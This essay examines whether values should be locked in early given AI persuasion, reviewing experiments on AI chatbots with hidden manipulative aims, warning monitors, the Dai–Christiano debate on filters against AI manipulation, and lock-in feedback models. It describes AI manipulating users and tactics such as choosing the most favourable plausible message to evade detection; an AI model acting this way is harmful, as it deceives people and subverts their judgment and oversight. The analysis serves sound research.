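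Warnings worked better when they pointed to a particular message as it appeared. In the experiment with the trip to Paris, some participants saw a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate AI classifier detected manipulation, the dog barked and named the suspected tactic. Participants who could dismiss the warning went along with 53.7 per cent of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7 per cent for those with no protection. Participants who had to write a reply to the dog went along with 63.0 per cent, which was not significantly different from either figure. Briefings before the conversation made no significant difference.

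The participants who complied less didn't flag more messages or report more awareness of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues infer that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate abilities. A simpler explanation is that the barking made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion. For eight of the ten manipulations, complying meant saying yes to the chatbot. The groups were also small, with about 30 people in each.

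Smith and colleagues found a larger effect with fuller explanations. In their main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the chat window labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording, and explained both the tactic and the aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the AI's aim than those of people who saw no explanations. Some may have reported less change because they didn't want to seem gullible, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

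These studies differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that people can correct for an influence if someone else finds it for them. That would give the assembly a weaker protection than early commitment, and according to the argument, no weaker protection can be enough (6). But the warning systems looked for flattery, favouritism and emotional pressure, and nobody has shown that a monitor could detect the kind of hidden false step in a moral argument that worried Wei Dai.

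The table shows which steps each experiment tested. A dash means that it gave no useful evidence on that step.

| Experiment | Noticing the slant | Noticing the change | Attributing the change | Correcting for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall, Johansson and Strandberg | – | 69% missed at least one reversal | – | – |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Most called the AI balanced | – | Most denied any influence | Warnings didn't help |
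| Ibrahim and colleagues | Explicit labels helped slightly | – | – | No reliable effect |
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | Partly accurate | – |
| Rahman, Cowan and Desai | – | The screen showed the old ranking | Fairly accurate | People moved anyway |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 80% flagged nothing | – | – | Immediate warnings helped |
| Smith and colleagues | Volunteers spotted crude attempts | – | – | Explanations helped |

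### Detection by other people

The experiments support the claim that people often fail to detect subtle influence on themselves, but they are also evidence that other people can detect it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that opinions had shifted by comparing people who had seen the suggestions with people who hadn't. In one experiment, they also compared people's opinions with what those same people had said weeks before.

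Outsiders can sometimes spot the slant too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had two team members read 150 of the chatbot's messages without knowing which were meant to be manipulative. Each recognised 45 of the 51 manipulative messages and wrongly suspected two of the other 99. Their task was easier than the participants' because they were looking for manipulation and weren't also planning a trip. An assembly could likewise assign someone to look for manipulation.

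With enough repeated judgments, researchers can even measure a change in a single person. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They made 150 of these judgments on their own before seeing any answers from a biased AI. Over 300 further trials, they changed their answer in about 33 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. A single moral verdict can vary from day to day for no particular reason, but an average over hundreds would be much steadier.

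How well would group comparison work for the assembly? Suppose that half of its 200 members take advice from AI and half don't, and that without the advice they would have voted 110 to 90. If ten advised members switch sides, the vote is tied. Support in the advised half has then fallen from 55 to 45 per cent. If members' underlying views follow a bell curve, this takes an average shift of about 0.25 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly

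*n* = 16 / *d*²

people in each group. For a shift of 0.25, that is about 250 people, and the assembly has only 100 in each half. AI advice could change the result without a clear difference between the two halves.

Recording everyone's views beforehand would help a great deal, because the assembly could then compare changes instead of final positions. If members' earlier and later answers would normally have a correlation of *ρ*, the number needed in each group falls to about

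*n* = 32(1 − *ρ*) / *d*².

With a correlation of 0.8, this is about 100, so the assembly could just manage it. A large public trial could detect smaller shifts, but the public might respond to the advisers differently.

Even a clear difference between groups can show only that advised members have moved on average, not which of them the AI moved. It also doesn't show that anyone's judgment is compromised, because honest arguments would also produce a difference. The assembly would still have to look at how the advisers had persuaded people.

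The members would also have to act on the finding. In the autocomplete experiment, learning about the bias afterwards didn't reverse the shift in people's opinions, and members whose values had changed might not feel the regret that some Claude users felt. It would be safer for the members to decide in advance, while they still agreed on what counted as a warning sign, what to do if the advised group's views shifted. They could, for example, agree to suspend the advisers or postpone the vote.

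Group comparison also needs people whom the AI hasn't influenced. Researchers can still ask a control group to write an essay without an assistant. But if nearly everyone took moral advice from AI every day, the few who refused would probably differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing the two groups would be a poor measure of the advice's effect. Old records would still show that views had changed, but not how much of the change was due to AI. The assembly would therefore have to set up its comparison before most members started using the advisers.

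## If compromise is hard to detect, how can anyone trust present judgment?

Fixing human values now requires trusting people's present judgment. But the argument for doing so says that people don't notice when AI has compromised their judgment (4). If that is true, the members of the assembly can't rule out that their own judgment is already compromised, and a vote this year might make compromised values permanent. If people can notice, the members could wait ten years, look for damage and correct it then, so they have much less reason to vote this year.

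An advocate can escape this dilemma if compromise is easier to rule out today than it will be in ten years. She could also point out that waiting is risky even if changes are easy to detect, because people who notice a change may not want to reverse it. But this second point gives her no reason to trust the members' current judgment.

### The evidence from dates

Her best reply is that the members can check when they formed their values, without having to examine their own minds. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, as CTV News reports, so a sixty-year-old member who has cared about the suffering of strangers since her twenties can't have got that concern from a chatbot. The member can also check how often she has used AI and what she has asked it about. This evidence would stay mostly reliable even if her judgment were compromised, since an AI adviser that had changed her view of animals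 would not have changed the dates on her old letters.

This reply also gives the advocate a needed difference between present and later judgment. If members took moral advice from AI for the next ten years, they could no longer say that strong AI persuasion was too new to have affected them.

Many people have already been exposed to AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure for ChatGPT alone. The figure was 900 million in late February, and 1.2 billion is about one in seven people alive. If the assembly used ChatGPT at the same rate as the world, about 29 of its 200 members would use it in any given week, enough to decide a close vote.

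Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests that weekly use is far from enough to compromise someone's judgment. But ChatGPT has so many users that even rare problems would occur often. If each user had one conversation a week, at least 120,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort someone's value judgments, at the rate Sharma and colleagues found for Claude.

So a typical member has to argue that her exposure was harmless, and dates alone can't show that. She needs to know what she discussed with AI, how such discussions affect people, and when AI persuasion became strong. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters began only in October 2025, but the writing assistant that shifted people's opinions without most of them noticing ran on GPT-3.5, a model from the time of ChatGPT's launch. Even a member who has never used a chatbot may be exposed indirectly, for example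 through a spouse who asks one for moral advice every evening.

Dates also can't show that anyone's values were good before 2022, since parents, schools, churches and governments had long been shaping them. At most, the dates can show that AI persuasion hasn't compromised present judgment.

The members could use the same evidence later. In ten years, they could consult the verdicts they wrote down before they had AI advisers and treat them as views AI had not yet influenced. If the records are good enough to justify trusting present judgment, they are also good enough to consult later, after the assembly has waited. The advocate would have to answer that the later members might read the records and still prefer their new values.

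### What a clean result is worth

A member can use her dates and exposure to estimate roughly how likely it is that AI has compromised her judgment, and further checks can raise or lower that estimate. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent for each of the 200 members, so that about 40 are compromised and 160 are sound. Each member then asks herself whether AI has compromised her judgment. This self-check flags 30 per cent of the compromised members and 20 per cent of the sound ones, because some people worry without cause. It clears 28 compromised members and 128 sound ones. A member who is cleared therefore still has a 28 in 156 chance of being compromised, or about 18 per cent, which is only slightly lower than the 20 per cent she started with.

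Suppose that outsiders compare each member's verdicts with her earlier ones and read her conversations with AI. Their check flags 80 per cent of the compromised members and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It clears the other 8 compromised members and 144 sound ones, so a cleared member has about a 5 per cent chance of being compromised.

In general, let *p* be the chance of compromise before a check, *a* the share of compromised people that the check flags, and *b* the share of sound people that it flags. After a clean result, the chance of compromise is

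*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)).

A check is useful only if *a* and *b* are far apart. If they are equal, a clean result does not change *p*.

The choice of check could decide the vote. If the flagged members stood aside, 28 compromised voters would remain after the self-check, enough to have turned a loss or a tie into a win by up to 56 votes. After the outside check, 8 would remain, enough to have done the same for a win by up to 16 votes. The self-check would also remove 32 sound members along with 12 compromised ones, while the outside check would remove 16 sound members and 32 compromised ones.

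These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for changes in values. But the experiments on awareness suggest that outsiders often see influence that the person affected misses, so the contrast is plausible.

A member can't make up for a weak self-check by repeating it. Ten clean results would lower the chance that she is compromised to about 6 per cent if they were independent, but they wouldn't be, because she would use the same judgment each time. Whatever hid the problem from one check would probably hide it from the next.

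Outsiders have a similar problem if the same AI has influenced them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as much time in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined. If one system gives moral advice to both the members and the people who check them, the checkers may come to share a member's new views and see nothing odd in them. Their checks would then be little better than the members' checks on themselves.

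The starting chance matters a great deal too, as the table shows for the same two checks.

| Chance before any check | After a clean self-check | After a clean outside check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 5% |
| 60% | 57% | 25% |

A member who has barely used AI might start with a 2 per cent chance of compromised judgment. Even without a check, she would be less likely to be compromised than a member who started at 20 per cent and passed the outside check. After ten years of AI advice, the starting chance might be 60 per cent, and passing the outside check would still leave a 25 per cent chance. The strongest argument for the reply from dates is that the same checks reassure people less as their exposure to AI grows. Better checks could reduce this effect, and ten years is long enough to build them.

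### When the origin of a belief should matter

Members will rarely know a figure like 20 per cent. Usually they will know only that AI might have influenced them, which is true of almost anything else too. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), the philosopher Katia Vavova asks when learning where a belief came from should lower a person's confidence in it.

An irrelevant influence, in her terms, is something that affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that his contemporaries who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and those that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted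 the distinction, and it disturbed him that he probably did so because he had gone to Oxford.

Vavova argues that an irrelevant influence is a reason to give up a belief only when it gives a person reason to think that error is probable, not merely possible. If every such influence were a reason, people would have to give up nearly all their beliefs, but if none were, someone who learned that a hypnotist had given her a belief could keep it without reconsidering it.

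She imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and find it convincing. The researchers then tell you that half the videos contained hidden cues, and that everyone who saw those cues found the data convincing. They won't say which video you saw. There is now a 50 per cent chance that the cues distorted your reading of the data. You can't find out by rereading the data, because it would look convincing either way. In the formula, *a* and *b* are equal.

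You also can't argue that because pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have been lucky enough to see the ordinary video. That argument is circular, since it relies on the belief in doubt. The experimenter could use the same argument to dismiss the worry, because she has no particular reason to think that anyone primed her.

Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief or on the arguments for it. She uses "mistaken" broadly, to include being irrational, being unreliable or violating one's own standards. An anti-realist can therefore apply the rule to their own values without supposing that there is a moral truth they have missed.

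Under this rule, a member who has asked a chatbot only about recipes can keep her confidence, although the chatbot might have affected her values. But if a trial shows that an adviser makes people care less about animals, a member who has spent a year discussing animals with it has independent reason to doubt her view of them. She can't dismiss that doubt by saying that the adviser was right and animals really do matter less than she used to think. Agreement among the members wouldn't help her either because, as Vavova notes, a lack of dissent doesn't make beliefs reliable if everyone is biased in the same way.

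The rule weakens the part of the dilemma that concerns present judgment. The objection was that people who can't detect compromise can't rule out their own. But requiring them to rule it out would impose a stricter rule, under which they must lower their confidence unless they have good independent reason to think they are not mistaken. Vavova rejects that rule because it leads to general scepticism. Someone who had to justify all her beliefs independently would first have to set them all aside, leaving her nothing to judge them with. If Vavova is right, members may trust their present judgment without proving it sound, as long as they have no good reason to think that AI has compromised it.

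This makes it reasonable for members to go on holding their values, but fixing those values for everyone requires more justification. A driver may reasonably believe that her brakes work and still have good reason to test them before a mountain pass. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", where learning about an irrelevant factor gives a person cause for worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person can still have a practical reason to do something about the worry. Many members in 2026 seem to be in this position, and the obvious response would be to look into their use of AI before the vote.

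Vavova's discussion of Cohen also suggests a defensible version of the reply from dates. She suggests that Cohen could have kept his belief if he had reason to think Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a teacher's personality, for example because Harvard's star philosopher was charismatic and Oxford's was dull. That reason would have nothing to do with the distinction itself. Likewise, members could prefer their judgment this year to their judgment in ten years because AI advisers will be more persuasive by then, whatever those advisers say about animals.

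However, the comparison has to include every independent reason to trust one judgment over the other. The later members would have had ten more years of evidence and argument, which counts in their favour without assuming anything about which values are right. The comparison can also only show which judgment is more reliable, and both might be too unreliable to lock in.

If AI has affected nearly all of a member's values, she may have no moral belief left from which to judge the rest. She would still have her factual beliefs, including the dates, and might infer from them that something had probably gone wrong, but she couldn't infer what to value instead. Vavova accepts that people sometimes get evidence of an error but can't correct for it, because they don't know which way the error has pushed them.

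### Could an equally capable AI recognise the manipulation?

An outside check can catch 80 per cent of compromised members only if someone, or something, can recognise that they have been compromised. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether AI could do this in a 2021 discussion under Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. The story imagines a society that handles AI more competently than Christiano expects, but the outcome is still bad.

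Dai asked how people in such a world would avoid manipulative messages without cutting themselves off from outsiders. Christiano expected them to ignore most messages from strangers and have AI systems read the rest first and describe what each was meant to achieve. Senders would often have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability, so they would pay for an attack even if the target discovered the harm only afterwards. He compared the problem to computer security, and thought it might prove too hard for civilisation to cope with but didn't seem especially hard in principle.

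Christiano's main argument is that attack and defence need similar abilities. To choose a manipulative message, an attacker's AI has to predict that the message will make Christiano do something for a reason he wouldn't endorse. An equally capable defending AI can make the same prediction and warn him. He acknowledged that defenders have one disadvantage, but thought they had advantages that could make up for it.

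Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. A filter would have to distinguish this from a normal conversation about ethics. Dai suggested that it might predict what an uncompromised Dai would say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an AI had compromised him. But people also change their minds honestly. If Dai reached a surprising moral conclusion by himself, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it could get him blocked.

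Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters let through than on what people think. Mistakes in the filters might be impossible to correct, because anyone who proposed a change would look like another attacker. So a safeguard against compromised judgment could freeze people's values, even if nobody had voted for that.

Christiano replied that he would judge messages by their effects rather than by whether the speaker seemed compromised. If a message would lead him to believe something false, his AI could explain the error. If it contained a threat, his AI could help him follow his own policy on threats. Dai answered that Christiano and his AI would both miss a philosophical error unless they already knew which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, and that nobody knows this.

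Christiano had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business, because he wants to postpone moral deliberation. He then worked through a simple version of Dai's case. Let *X* be the judgment he would reach after ideal deliberation, and *X*′ the judgment he actually reaches. His AI sees *X*′ and acts on its best estimate of *X*. An attacker sends him a message to distort *X*′, hoping to shift the AI's estimate of *X* as well.

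If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, this can't work in any direction that the attacker can predict. Write *K* for all that the AI knows before it sees *X*′, including who sent the message and why. Its estimate starts as E(*X* | *K*), the expected value of *X* given *K*, and becomes E(*X* | *K*, *X*′) once it sees Christiano's judgment. By a basic rule of probability, the average of the later estimate over everything he might say is equal to the earlier one:

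E( E(*X* | *K*, *X*′) | *K* ) = E(*X* | *K*).

Suppose a message makes Christiano rate the importance of animals 15 points too high on a scale of 100. An AI that knows this will read his 70 as 55. But if a message would make him say 90 whatever he would otherwise have concluded, the AI learns nothing from his answer and keeps its earlier estimate.

The mathematics is sound, but it protects the AI's estimate, while Christiano still believes 70. In an assembly, the members' votes are *X*′, and the result would be safe only if an AI could correct the votes before anyone counted them. Few parliaments would accept that, and it would give enormous power to whoever built the AI. Christiano also listed ways reality is more complicated than the model. Nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, an AI that defers to people does more than treat their opinions as evidence, and an attacker may know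 things about other people that the defender doesn't.

He then considered an attacker whose AI never sends anything unnatural. It generates several messages that a person might plausibly send and picks the one that most favours its conclusion. No single message reveals the attack, but over time a defender would notice that they all favour the same conclusion. If the AI always picks the most favourable of four messages, an honest speaker would make the same choice ten times in a row by chance in only about one conversation in a million.

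But an honest speaker also selects what to say. Someone with good reasons to think that animals matter will keep making points in favour of that conclusion. Christiano granted that the defender may be unable to tell an honest speaker from an attacker, because it never sees the messages that the attacker rejected. He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the defender and its AI don't, or when people want the AI to defer to a process involving others.

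Another safety researcher suggested to Dai that an AI could get around this by warning its user that a letter looked one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and asking whether she still wanted to read it. Dai doubted this would help. Bad counterarguments can be persuasive too, so the AI could give the same warning about almost any letter, including an honest one. And a user who asked her AI for the strongest counterarguments might be letting it manipulate her instead.

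The dispute depends mostly on whether predicting a message's effect is enough to know that it is manipulative. It nearly is for flattery and threats, because people already know that they don't want those to decide their moral views. It isn't for a long argument about ethics, because an AI might accurately predict that the argument will make a member care less about animals without knowing whether she should. Christiano's case is therefore convincing for influences that people can already say they would reject, and Dai's for those they can't yet judge.

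Christiano's argument also depends on the defender being as well equipped as the attacker. The members would have trouble arranging this if the same company supplied both their advisers and their filters. They would have to use different suppliers, and the filter would need nearly as much information about each member as the adviser had.

If Christiano is right about most attacks, the assembly can have a good outside check both now and in ten years, so it has little reason to hurry. If Dai is right, some compromised judgment will pass every check, today as well as in ten years. Voting this year would then leave less time for the members' judgment to be compromised, but it wouldn't show that this hadn't already happened.

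The members would also have to be just as suspicious of the case for voting early, since it is a philosophical argument too, and an adviser might choose it because it frightens people into acting. Most of its premises were in print before ChatGPT existed, but a member who finds it convincing in 2026 may still have first heard it from a chatbot.

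## Would changes in values caused by AI be permanent?

Changes in values can last for decades after the influence that caused them has ended. There is much less evidence that later generations couldn't undo such changes or wouldn't want to, and the case for early commitment depends on that stronger claim (5).

A change in values could be "permanent" in three senses. It could last for the rest of someone's life, as it would if an AI adviser convinced a member of the assembly that animals matter less than she thought, and she still believed it at eighty. It could last for generations, if her whole country came to believe it and went on teaching it after she died. Or it could last forever, if nobody was ever again both able and willing to return to the old view. Only the third would make the damage as lasting as a lock-in, since a society can hold a view for centuries and then give it up, as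 happened with the acceptance of slavery. If people would recover within sixty years, the harm during those years would have to be terrible to justify binding everyone to fixed values for thousands of years.

### How much remains after some months

When a single conversation with an AI shifts people's opinions, most of the shift later fades, but the fading seems to slow over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with an AI, typically for about nine minutes. A month after talking to GPT-4o, they retained 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate change. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, about 15 per cent of the AI's effect on policy opinions remained.

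If changes in opinion faded at a constant rate, with about 40 per cent of the effect surviving each month, only about 1 per cent would be left after five months. The two experiments used different models and different issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer. Nobody has followed the participants for long enough to know whether that part disappears too.

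Many studies of AI persuasion don't measure whether changes last. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports belief changes among 1,035 people immediately after a conversation, and notes that they might reflect only momentary compliance. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of persuasive conversations, comes closer to everyday advice, because each participant discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks. But four weeks is short, and the topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation, so it provides little evidence about values. The follow-ups on moral judgments, in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues and in Hong Kong, came after only two weeks.

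### What was left of two German regimes

Chatbots are too new for anyone to have measured their effects over decades. But two German regimes spent years trying to shape what people believed, and researchers later surveyed people who had lived under them.

The economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, studied people who had lived in communist East Germany. The Allies' bargaining and the positions of their armies determined the border between the two German states, so West Germans are a reasonable guide to what East Germans would have thought without communism. In 1997 and 2002, people in both parts of the country answered a large survey about who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care.

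In 1997, seven years after reunification, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs and education to want the state to do most or all of this. The gap was largest among older people. Depending on the question, it was 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier.

By 2002, the gap had shrunk by between 2.3 and 6.9 points. About two thirds of the change came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at this pace the gap would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification.

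The gap between East and West Germans lasted longer than expected. When the survey asked the same questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 only on support for the unemployed. Individual East Germans had, on average, stopped moving towards the Western view, and most of the remaining convergence came from generational change. At the pace of those fifteen years, the gap on support for the sick would take another 98 years to close. Even some people born in the 1990s to East German parents wanted more from the state than their West German peers, though they had never lived under communism themselves. This difference was clear on only some of the questions.

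As with the AI conversations, a forecast based on the early years would have been too optimistic about recovery. But the East Germans' judgment wasn't necessarily compromised. Some may have thought that the old system looked after people better, and high unemployment after reunification gave them new reasons to want a strong state. These questions are also about social policy, which people with the same values can disagree about.

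Hatred of a whole people is closer to a value. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to study Germans who had grown up under the Nazis. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to all three of a set of questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6 per cent of everyone else. After allowing for education and other differences, the gap was 5.8 percentage points.

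People born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15 years old when the war ended, and they then spent half a century in a country that no longer taught them to hate Jews. So a change in values can last for most of a person's life. The surveys can't show how much of the indoctrination had faded, because nobody had asked the same questions in 1945. Nine in ten of these people weren't committed antisemites by this strict definition, although their views were more hostile on average than other people's.

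The indoctrination worked best in places that were already prejudiced. Voigtländer and Voth compared the surveys with votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912, and found that the 1930s generation differed most from other generations where those parties had done well. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town made no detectable difference. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that schools and youth organisations mattered more because they reached children everywhere. If AI works similarly, the changes most likely to last are those that strengthen a view people already partly hold, especially if AI reaches them as children.

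Some of the effect also passed to people the Nazis never taught. In towns where the indoctrination had been most effective, people born after 1945, and even those born after 1975, were more antisemitic than the towns' earlier voting would predict. But across the country, each generation born after the 1930s was much less antisemitic than the one that went to school under the Nazis.

The two studies are good evidence that a shift can last for decades, both in individuals and in a society. They are also evidence of gradual recovery, which counts against the claim that nobody would reverse the change.

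### When the influence never stops

Both regimes ended, and their schools and propaganda ended with them. An AI adviser could keep talking to people for as long as they wanted advice, and to their children too.

This matters because so much of the recovery in Germany came from new generations. Suppose that AI shifts the values of a whole population, that 2 per cent of adults are replaced by younger ones each year, and that nobody who has been shifted ever changes back. If the newcomers take over a fraction *h* of the shift from their elders, the share of the original shift that remains after *t* years is

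(1 − 0.02(1 − *h*))^*t*.

If newcomers to the population take over none of the shift in values, half of it is gone after about 34 years. If they take over half of it, as children might from their parents, this takes about 69 years. If AI influences every new generation as strongly as it influenced the last, *h*, the share that newcomers take over, is 1 and the shift never shrinks. Beth Barnes's worry about personalised tutors matters here because the tutors could reach children before they had any other values for comparison.

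But one-sided influence can go on for decades without making people want to keep it. East Germany's government controlled the schools and the press for forty years, and in 1989 its citizens demonstrated against it in huge numbers. Many could also watch West German television, so they knew of an alternative. Yet the protesters kept some of the attitudes the government had taught them as they grew up. In a 1997 survey, people who said they had joined the demonstrations or the opposition still wanted more from the state than West Germans did on most questions.

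Continued influence also has to push values in roughly the same direction. Companies replace their AI models often, and a new model might undo what an old one did. For a change to become permanent, something would have to make each new model push the same way or keep people from listening to anything else.

### AI that learns from the people it has changed

The way AI is trained could make these changes permanent. Companies train AI partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. If an AI shifts its users' values, the next version will be trained partly on their new views, and it may then shift people further or keep them where they are.

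*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a loop of this kind. In the model, many people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person regularly gets a little evidence of her own, and tells the AI what she thinks and how sure she is. The AI combines everyone's views and reports the result. Each person then treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion. This makes her more confident than she should be, and her excess confidence feeds into the AI's next report, which she again treats as independent evidence.

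Let *n* be the number of people, *f* the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and *g* the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. Everyone eventually reaches the right answer if

*n* × *f* × *g* ≤ 1.

If the product is greater than 1, the chance that they settle on the right answer is zero. Each trip around the loop multiplies the old confidence by this product, but new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so it soon counts for almost nothing. For an assembly of 200 members, weights of only 0.1 on each side give a product of 2. After ten trips around the loop, the members' first opinions would count about a thousand times as much as they did at the start.

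Because the condition is a product, either side can break the loop. If the developers and the members both halved their weights, the product would fall to 0.5 and new evidence would eventually prevail. Developers could do this by relying less on members' recent opinions, and members by trusting the AI less. Qiu and colleagues also mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions as counteracting forces. The model leaves these out, along with conversations between people. It also assumes that members can't recognise their own opinions when the AI repeats them, though real people might learn to.

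The researchers also had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority on controversial questions. When the question was how history should judge the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people began in two camps but held nearly the same view after 200 rounds. The simulation shows how the loop could work, but copies of one language model may agree with an authority more readily than people do.

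The evidence from real users is mixed. In a large collection of conversations with GPT models, the range of ideas in people's own messages fell suddenly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence of the loop, but in some cases the range of ideas grew over time. A new version can also change who uses a model and what they use it for, which would affect the range of ideas even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

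Even if the loop is real, it wouldn't necessarily take people far from their present values. In the model, the AI has no opinions of its own, so the group gets stuck on whatever its members happened to think early on. If the loop started today, it might fix something close to present values without a vote or any check on whether they were worth fixing. It would pose the kind of danger the advocate describes only if something else had shifted people's values first.

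### Values that wander and don't come back

Value learning could produce a loop even if the AI serves people faithfully. The AI tries to satisfy human values, but its actions also change them, and it then has to satisfy the changed values. Some writers compare this to a car that steers by a weather vane fixed to its own front. The car's movement affects the vane, so nobody can tell in advance where the car will go.

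Under the influence of highly persuasive AI, values might settle, keep moving in one direction, swing back and forth like fashions, or drift indefinitely with no set direction. Most people might approve of each small change as it came, yet after enough changes, people might hold values that those at the start would have found worthless.

The simplest model of changing values is a random walk, in which each year moves a population's values by a typical distance *s* in a random direction. After *t* years, their typical distance from the starting point is *s*√*t*, so after a hundred years they are about ten times as far away as after one. They are also unlikely to return by chance. A random walk on a grid is certain to return to its start eventually in two dimensions, but the chance falls to about a third in three dimensions and about 7 per cent in eight, and values can vary in many more than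 eight ways.

If values changed in a random walk, the change would be permanent in the sense that the old values would probably never return. There would be no value lock-in, though, because no set of values would stay dominant.

Even a weak pull back towards the original values limits how far values typically drift. If a tenth of the accumulated change disappears each year, the typical distance never exceeds about 2.3*s*, however long the process continues. Human nature may supply such a pull. People everywhere get hungry, love their children and dislike being cheated, and a culture that ignores these things has difficulty keeping its members. But the pull would weaken if people used genetic engineering or brain implants to change human nature, as some of the same writers expect. Those technologies would then be part of the problem, along with persuasive AI.

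People have proposed several ways to stabilise the loop, all with drawbacks. An AI could follow the average of human values over a long period, but that would only slow the changes in values. It could try to work out what people would value if AI had never influenced them, but that gets harder as AI becomes involved in everything they do. Some reply that an AI clever enough to understand the problem, and faithful enough to care about it, wouldn't simply follow people's most recent wishes. That may be right, but somebody would still have to decide which earlier wishes it should respect instead.

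### What would stop people from going back?

People whose values an AI has changed may come to trust it more than they trust its critics. A member who has adopted an adviser's view of animals will tend to find that adviser wise and its opponents confused. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, growing trust raises *g* and can push the loop past its threshold. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people came to see an AI as more competent and useful over only five days.

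Yet a member whom one AI can persuade can probably be persuaded by another. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who had talked to different kinds of human persuaders. Those results give no reason to think that an AI arguing the other way couldn't have changed their minds again. Persuasive AI could make values less stable in general, which is a different danger from making one set permanent. A member's values would be stuck only if she listened to only one AI, and a competitor with a better reputation or a public scandal about her AI adviser could be enough to make her listen to others.

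People whose values have changed may also not want to change them back. AI safety researchers often argue that an agent with a clear goal will refuse to change it. Gandhi, in the usual example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. But if somebody slipped him the pill, he would refuse the antidote, because he would then want to kill people.

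That argument applies to people only in part, because they have more than one goal and an influence seldom changes everything they care about. A member who has stopped caring about animals may still hate being manipulated. If she learns how the adviser changed her mind, she could reconsider for that reason, even if she doesn't miss her old concern. Other people will have resisted the influence or never encountered it, and they can argue for the old view. To remove all desire to return to the old values, AI would have to change nearly everyone, including their attitude to being manipulated, and then do the same to their children.

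Finally, people with changed values could use AI to keep those values in power. They could train it to teach only their view, or give it authority that no later vote could take away. This is the most direct route to permanence, because it would work even if many people wanted to return to the earlier values. The people in charge would still have to agree with each other and outlast any rival with different values. Defeat in war ended Nazi indoctrination, but if a system like this were worldwide, there would be no outside power to defeat it.

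Changes in values caused by AI would be permanent only if some institution or technology could hold values in place, and the same is true of an early commitment to human values. An advocate who says that corrupted values could be locked in therefore has to accept that good ones could be too, and someone who doubts that her commitment would last should have similar doubts about the danger it is meant to prevent.

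Historical evidence can't show whether people would ever undo a change like this. Researchers can measure recovery only from influences that ended, and in Germany they knew what to look for because other people had kept different views. If a change had reached everyone and lasted, later generations would probably regard it as moral progress and see nothing to recover from. The German surveys are poor evidence that permanent change is impossible, but they don't show that it is likely either. The claim that nobody would undo the change depends on a forecast that AI will keep influencing people in one direction, reach almost everyone, and leave no rival able to change their minds.

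## What could be fixed now, and would it stay fixed?

The assembly could agree on a text this year, but nobody can yet build anything that would keep its meaning fixed for centuries. Advanced AI might eventually do that. However, people would also talk to the AI that guarded the commitment, and it could shift their values towards its own, which is the kind of influence the commitment was meant to prevent.

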